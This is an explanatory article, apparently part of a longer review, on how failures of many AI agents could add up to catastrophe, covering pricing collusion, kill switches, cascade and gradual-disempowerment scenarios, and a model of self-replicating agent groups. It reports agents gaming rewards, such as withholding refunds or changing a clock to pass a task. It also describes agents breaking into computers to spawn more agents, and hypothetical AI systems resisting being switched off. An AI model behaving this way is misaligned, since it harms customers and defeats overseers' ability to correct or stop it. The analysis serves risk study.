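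A few well-chosen changes to the market can still reveal a lot about an agent. Tran and Yu trained one pricing agent against copies of itself, and it appeared to compete, adding 0.50 to its cost when the competitive mark-up was 0.47. They then multiplied all costs and values by ten, as if the market had switched currency. The competitive mark-up rose to about 4.7, but the agent still added only 0.50, because it had learned a fixed number that happened to suit the original market.

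Test results also depend on which rivals the agent faces. Copies of that agent never systematically undercut one another in training, so it had no reason to learn how to respond to a price cut. A company that tested it only against copies of itself would learn little about how it would respond to an aggressive competitor.

The BIS simulation with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank tests trading agents in a simulated market. Central banks can create a crisis there without endangering a real market, then run it again with different models or safeguards. The simulation cannot rule out behaviour that depends on traders, data or connections it leaves out.

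### Stopping an agent after an alarm

Trading halts are the best-established automatic response. The Chicago exchange's five-second halt interrupted the fall of the E-mini in 2010, and American exchanges also halt trading in all shares if the S&P 500 falls far enough in a day. A kill switch acts on a particular firm or program, for instance by cancelling all its waiting orders. Rate limits are milder because they let an activity continue but cap its speed. AWS promised such a limit for its load balancers after the 2025 failure.

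These safeguards respond to quantities that computers can measure almost instantly, such as prices, losses or the number of requests. They suit crashes and runaway loops better than collusion, because a regret audit may need thousands of rounds and a cartel's prices may never move sharply enough to trigger a halt. It is also unclear what a pricing agent should do when stopped, since freezing a high price leaves customers paying it.

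Stopping an agent can also cause harm. In 2010, for example, many trading programs paused independently, which left some shares with almost no buyers. A trading firm that stops between two offsetting transactions may be left with a large risk. An agent stopped halfway through repairing a server may leave it worse than before. If many firms set their kill switches to trigger at the same loss, they may all leave the market together. Delaying each switch by a random amount would be a poor remedy during a crash.

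Expecting a halt can also encourage traders to sell before it begins. China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within the first week, after it had halted trading on two days.

Whether an automatic stop is worthwhile depends partly on how many alarms are false. Let q be the share of alarms that are real, L the loss that a stop prevents when the alarm is real, and K the cost of each stop. Stopping at every alarm pays only if:

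q · L > K

If one alarm in 13 is real, stopping an agent at every alarm is worthwhile only if the loss prevented each time the alarm is real is more than 13 times the cost of a stop. A cheaper first response is justified by a smaller loss. Idowu and colleagues suggest removing some of an agent's tools or communication channels, or limiting it to low-value transactions, before excluding it. A company could also require a person to approve payments while staff investigated.

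The market-wide kill switch that Breeden raised for trading agents would need a way to tell their orders from everyone else's, and somebody with the authority to use it across several exchanges. Removing every agent at once could repeat the shortage of buyers seen in the 2010 flash crash on a larger scale.

### What is in force and what is only proposed

The more specifically a method targets AI agents, the less likely it is to be in regular use.

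| Method | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Screens of bids and prices | Regulators and public buyers use them in several markets |
| Trading halts and trading firms' kill switches | In force in major financial markets |
| Central bank simulations of trading agents | On trial |
| Forced price cuts, and revision or veto of an agent's price | Researchers have tested them in simulated markets |
| Compulsory regret audits, whistleblower agents and a market-wide kill switch for AI | Proposed |

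EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders in an emergency. They also require records that identify the algorithm behind an order, so a form of agent identifier already exists in financial markets. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. US rules require brokers to apply automatic risk limits before orders reach an exchange. All these requirements apply whether or not the trading program uses AI.

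The EU's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to log their activity and to have a way for people to stop them. These include some systems that help run electricity supply and other critical infrastructure, but not an ordinary shop's pricing agent. European competition authorities can also change what rivals know about each other. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2016 container shipping case in which the European Commission made companies stop publishing future prices that they were not bound to charge.

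In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software. The settlement targeted the use of competitors' non-public information, according to Keppo and colleagues. That restriction would not affect agents that learn to avoid competition by watching public prices. San Francisco banned rent-setting algorithms the same year. Hartline, Wang and Zhang criticise the ban because it also excludes software that might increase competition.

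Four British regulators published a joint paper on agents on 31 March 2026. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the paper warns businesses to monitor pricing agents for collusion but is not a statement of policy. The Competition and Markets Authority, one of the four, had already issued guidance for companies that use agents, and it can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The paper mainly proposes further research and discussion, and considers existing regulation adequate. The law firm doubts this because some of the harms in the paper seem unlike anything existing regulation was designed to address.

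## How small failures could add up to a catastrophe

No agent failure on record has caused a catastrophe. The case that agent failures could cause one rests on arguments about how small failures might combine or build up. Each argument as a whole is a thought experiment, but real cases and simulations provide evidence about many of the steps.

Darius and colleagues distinguish sudden systemic risks, such as a national blackout after a mistake in an AI-run electricity network, from slow ones that gradually weaken a society. Their example of a slow risk is the way social media, ranking algorithms and public opinion affect one another and increase polarisation. A slow decline would be less obvious than a sudden failure, and could be well under way before anybody agreed that it was happening.

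### A sudden cascade

The best-developed scenario of sudden catastrophe is in *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a review of a book by the security expert Bruce Schneier, published on his website, Schneier on Security. The article describes a "Great Agentic Cascade" in July 2028, which it says is fictional. In this scenario, a minor bug leads to days of chaos, hundreds of deaths and trillions of dollars in stock market losses, although most of the agents respond sensibly to what they can observe.

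| Step in the story | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| A bug disables a company that manages traffic for many internet services | Live use: a fault at AWS disrupted many services in October 2025 |
| Customers' agents start replacement servers at other cloud firms | Simple rules already add servers in live use, but a mass move between providers is conjecture |
| Agents at those firms mistake the rush for a cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow down existing ones | Live use in part: AWS's health checks wrongly removed working equipment. The mistaken attack alarm is conjecture |
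| Companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and power companies' agents impose rolling blackouts | Conjecture |
| Millions of driverless cars pull over and trap ambulances and fire engines | Live use on a small scale: waiting Waymo cars added to congestion in San Francisco |
| Small investors' agents chase the price swings until all markets have to close | Live use for simple programs in 2010, simulation for agents that learn or use language models |

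The jump in electricity demand is the weakest step. When computing work moves from one building to another, most of its electricity use moves too. Total demand might therefore rise only a little, although a local network could still be overloaded. In the closest real case, data centres in northern Virginia caused trouble in 2024 by suddenly drawing less power from the grid.

A chain of events is also less likely than any of its links. If each of the five steps after the bug had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. The article accepts that experts could quibble with its details, but argues that the variety of agents matters more than any particular story. This defence is reasonable, because with 100 independent chains, each with a 3% chance, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one running to the end. But nobody knows how many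 such chains exist or how likely they are, and chains that share an unlikely step would not be independent.

Even in the story, people close the markets and restore some order. The scenario is therefore an argument that small failures could cause a very expensive and deadly week, but not that they could cause a permanent loss.

### Getting what we can measure

The slow scenarios begin with agents that seem to be doing well. In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He rejects the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

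Suppose a city uses agents to reduce crime and judges them by the number of crimes reported. The agents could lower that number by preventing burglaries or by making them tedious to report. At first, residents would notice the difference and the city would correct the target. Such failures could become catastrophic only if agents came to run much of society in this way and their work became too complicated for people to recognise what had gone wrong.

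There is good evidence that a measure can differ from what people want. In simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a record bank balance partly by withholding refunds, and OpenAI's real training process rewarded an agent that changed its computer's clock to complete a task. The other two premises are conjecture. In both examples, people discovered what the agent had done, although they had to look beyond the score.

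Christiano thought people would probably solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. In the second part of the essay, he describes a different danger, in which training produces systems that seek influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

### Companies that deal with each other

AI safety researcher Andrew Critch and computer scientist Stuart Russell describe how competition between firms could lead to catastrophe in their 2023 "production web" scenario, quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In this scenario, companies automate their internal work to become faster, then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals also close faster. People cannot agree on when to slow this down. Eventually the automated companies supply one another with everything they need, have no commercial reason to protect human well-being,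 and become harmful.

Suppose automated companies spend a fraction f of their income on one another and pay the rest to people as wages or dividends. Each pound that a person spends at these companies then generates 1 ÷ (1 − f) pounds of total sales before it has all returned to people. If f is 0.9, that is £10. Only a tenth of the companies' sales are to people, but all of their business still depends on people's spending. Similarly, a steelmaker today sells almost nothing to households but would go bankrupt without their spending.

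The web becomes independent only if f reaches 1, or if the companies can keep growing on resources they already own. More trade between machines is therefore not enough. The machines or their companies would also need lasting control of energy, land and factories, with nobody able or willing to direct them towards human needs.

Many trading firms already automate most of their trading decisions, which supports the first step. The closed web is conjecture, and there is little evidence even for the second step, since agents still make few purchases and FMSB knew of no autonomous dealing between AI systems in trading.

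Critch is far more pessimistic than this evidence requires. In a 2024 text quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he gives an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence and go extinct as a result, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. These are personal estimates, and no one can check them against past cases.

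### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, and also simply because the systems need human work.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
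4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for instance, and then grow richer under the new law.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose control of their future and perhaps the means to survive.

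The second claim contributes most to the debate. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. These needs don't depend on any law. Companies in the United States have needed people as both customers and workers, since consumers account for about 70% of spending and labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century.

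History provides some evidence for the first three claims. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This is evidence about dependence on taxpayers, not about AI. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they already exist when it happens.

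Simulated shops and OpenAI's training records give the fourth claim limited support, because they show agents exploiting a badly chosen reward. The tobacco industry's long campaign to influence laws and attitudes supports the fifth, although people rather than AI agents ran it. The sixth claim is conjecture.

The outcome might not look like a disaster. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford basic necessities.

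Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the profits of AI to pay everyone an income would move the problem elsewhere, because people would then rely for their living on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and strengthening democratic institutions. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

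*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the remedy would have to come after deployment, through managing how society adopts AI and meeting the needs of the people it displaces. Testing each agent before release would do little to help if the economy no longer needed workers.

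### A weakened society and a final shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. One is a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by one superintelligent system. The other is "accumulative": many smaller disruptions gradually make society less able to recover, until a shock that it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

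Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made people unsure what to believe, surveillance has spread, and trading programs make markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, riots follow, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

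The cyberattack in this scenario is deliberate, so it is misuse rather than emergent behaviour. The fragility that lets it succeed would be unintended. Overloaded power lines and the AWS outage show that failures can spread through networks. The claims that AI is making society as a whole less resilient and that the collapse would be permanent are conjecture.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach the whole world, but it does little to show that the damage would be permanent, since the supply chains recovered.

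She also answers the complaint that such a complicated process would be impossible to track, arguing that complexity is a reason to look for thresholds and early warnings. However, she does not estimate where the thresholds lie or say which signals would show that one was near.

Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both contributed to Hammond and colleagues' classification of multi-agent risks, so the warnings in the three works are not fully independent, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem.

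### Groups that can do more than their members

All the slow scenarios assume that agents become very capable. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have argued that no single agent may need to, because general intelligence could first arise in a group of agents that have different skills, divide up tasks and combine their results. They also expect agents to form their own economies, trading at a scale and speed that people cannot directly supervise, and propose designing these markets so that problems do not spread freely.

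Tests on real systems support the modest part of this claim, that agents can achieve more together than alone. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could not have achieved as much alone, but what the group did was still far from general intelligence. Working in a group can also make agents less effective, as it did when agents in the AI Village searched for a made-up contact list.

A group of agents could become more dangerous still if it could add members. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, study agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. The paper uses an idea from ecology. In 1932 Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In some species cooperation matters so much that a small population dies out while a larger one grows, which ecologists call the strong Allee effect.

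Let N be the number of active agents. In each period, of length τ, they make one joint attempt to gain more computing power, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ new agents, on average, for every existing one. In the same period the group loses a fraction μ of its agents, because they run out of resources or somebody shuts them down. The population then changes at this rate:

τ · dN/dt = N · (κ · p(N) − μ)

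It grows if p(N) is greater than μ ÷ κ and shrinks if p(N) is smaller. When agents work alone, their chance of success does not depend on N, so a large group does no better than a small one. When they cooperate, Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance rises with the size of the group:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) · (N ÷ N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much cooperation helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ ÷ κ gives the critical size:

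N_crit = N₀ · ((1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In the paper's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, and growth requires a success rate of 20%. β is 0.035, so doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Even so, the formula gives a threshold of 16 × (0.9 ÷ 0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see that the group could not sustain itself, and might wrongly conclude that 1,000 copies of the same agent were safe.

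By the same formula, if defenders removed agents twice as fast, growth would require a 40% success rate, and the threshold would rise from 463 to about 1.7 million. If the 16 agents were more capable and succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would fall to about 90.

### What the threshold depends on

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and set out its assumptions:

- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the group grows.
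- Agents share their work so well that a group twice as large does twice as much useful work.
- Each further level of search solves the same share of the remaining cases, but costs several times as much work as the level before. This produces the formula for p(N).
- A success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group, and computers to run them never become scarce.
- Larger groups are no easier to detect, so the fraction lost stays constant.

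The assumption about additions is crucial. It makes sense if one break-in gives every agent a way to start another agent. But if each success added 50 agents regardless of the group's size, losses would still grow with N and eventually exceed the additions, so the population would level off. The last assumption is also doubtful, because a thousand agents probably leave more traces than ten.

Crawley and Tanaka test less favourable kinds of cooperation. If agents duplicate some of one another's work, the threshold in their example rises to 1,714. If useful work levels off as the group grows, the threshold is about 550, but no group grows when β is below about 0.026. If agents in large groups hinder one another, a population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

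There is very little evidence about the real value of β. OpenAI has published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software weaknesses. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to these results and got values between 0.025 and 0.069. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, that range puts the threshold between about 90 and 1,800 agents. Each fit uses three data points, and the test did not ask agents to set up further agents.

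The Hugging Face attack is partial evidence for one step. Crawley and Tanaka count an existing agent that joins the group as an addition, and many agents joined. But OpenAI had started all of them, and the attack slowed when many of their runs ended. Nobody has observed a population of agents that sustains its own growth, and it is unclear from the model whether any current group is close to the threshold.

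Crawley and Tanaka recommend gradually increasing the number of agents in a controlled environment and measuring how their success rate changes. This seems worthwhile even if the model is wrong. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity cover at most 16 agents.

### Past failures were short

Automated failures have so far stopped quickly, which is a reason to doubt that they would add up to a catastrophe. The 2010 crash reversed after a five-second trading halt, and AWS restored its services in under a day. Such failures rarely destroy much physical property, so work can resume once people have repaired the software.

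This record is reassuring about similar failures, but each past failure ended because somebody could interrupt it. The Chicago exchange had prepared its halt in advance, and AWS's engineers controlled the equipment they had to restart. No one has comparable control over cloud firms, power companies, driverless cars and stock markets together. A cascade across all four could also do harm within minutes, while the organisations involved were still trying to contact one another.

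Sceptics have a stronger case about collusion. Prices set by language-model agents generally moved closer to the competitive level as the number of sellers rose from three to five, so price-fixing is unlikely to cause a worldwide disaster. This reasoning does not apply to correlated responses, because their total effect grows with the number of agents.

### Switching agents off

Operators can also withdraw an agent's access. Hugging Face cut off its attackers, and AISI stopped all its test runs within an hour of noticing a problem. Agents need computers, electricity and permissions, and in nearly every known case people still controlled these.

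In his reply, given in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagines a later stage, when the world has delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Such resistance assumes systems far more powerful than today's, but people could become dependent on AI agents much sooner, even if the agents did not resist.

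Suppose a hospital uses an agent to schedule its staff. In the first month, switching it off would cause only an afternoon of confusion, because the former schedulers still work there. Five years later they have left, the agent coordinates with agents at suppliers and other hospitals, and nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. A warning sign that would have justified switching the agent off in the first month might no longer be enough. Operators would still have the authority to switch it off, but they would be less and less willing to do so.

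This mechanism is plausible, but its strength is unknown. Firms can reduce the risk by keeping trained staff and practising without the agent, but they then lose some of the savings that led them to adopt it. A competitor that skips the practice will have lower costs until something goes wrong.

### Whether society would push back

The strongest criticism of the slow scenarios is that they leave out opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios slide towards disaster without organising, striking, changing the law or fighting back. Jedlička considers this implausible because people have always helped to decide how they use a technology. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention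 as an open door that people may still decline to go through.

Moderate opposition could be enough to stop the pressure to adopt AI from growing. Suppose each round of adoption increases the pressure for the next by 20%, which is a loop gain of 1.2. If protests, laws and changed habits remove a fifth of that pressure in every round, the gain falls to 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the pressure fades. If they remove only a tenth, the gain is 1.08 and the pressure keeps growing. The disagreement is largely about whether the real gain is above or below 1, which nobody has measured.

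Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and describes citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account their resistance leads governments to impose more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the laws and attitudes that might restrain them, and that countries would fear falling behind if they held back alone. They give reasons why opposition might fail, but little evidence of how often it would.

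Jedlička does not expect opposition to make the transition calm either. He uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt change in society caused by people expecting very advanced AI, whether or not it arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe a sound bank will fail, and so cause it to fail. Investors who feared a crash among trading agents could likewise cause one by selling first.
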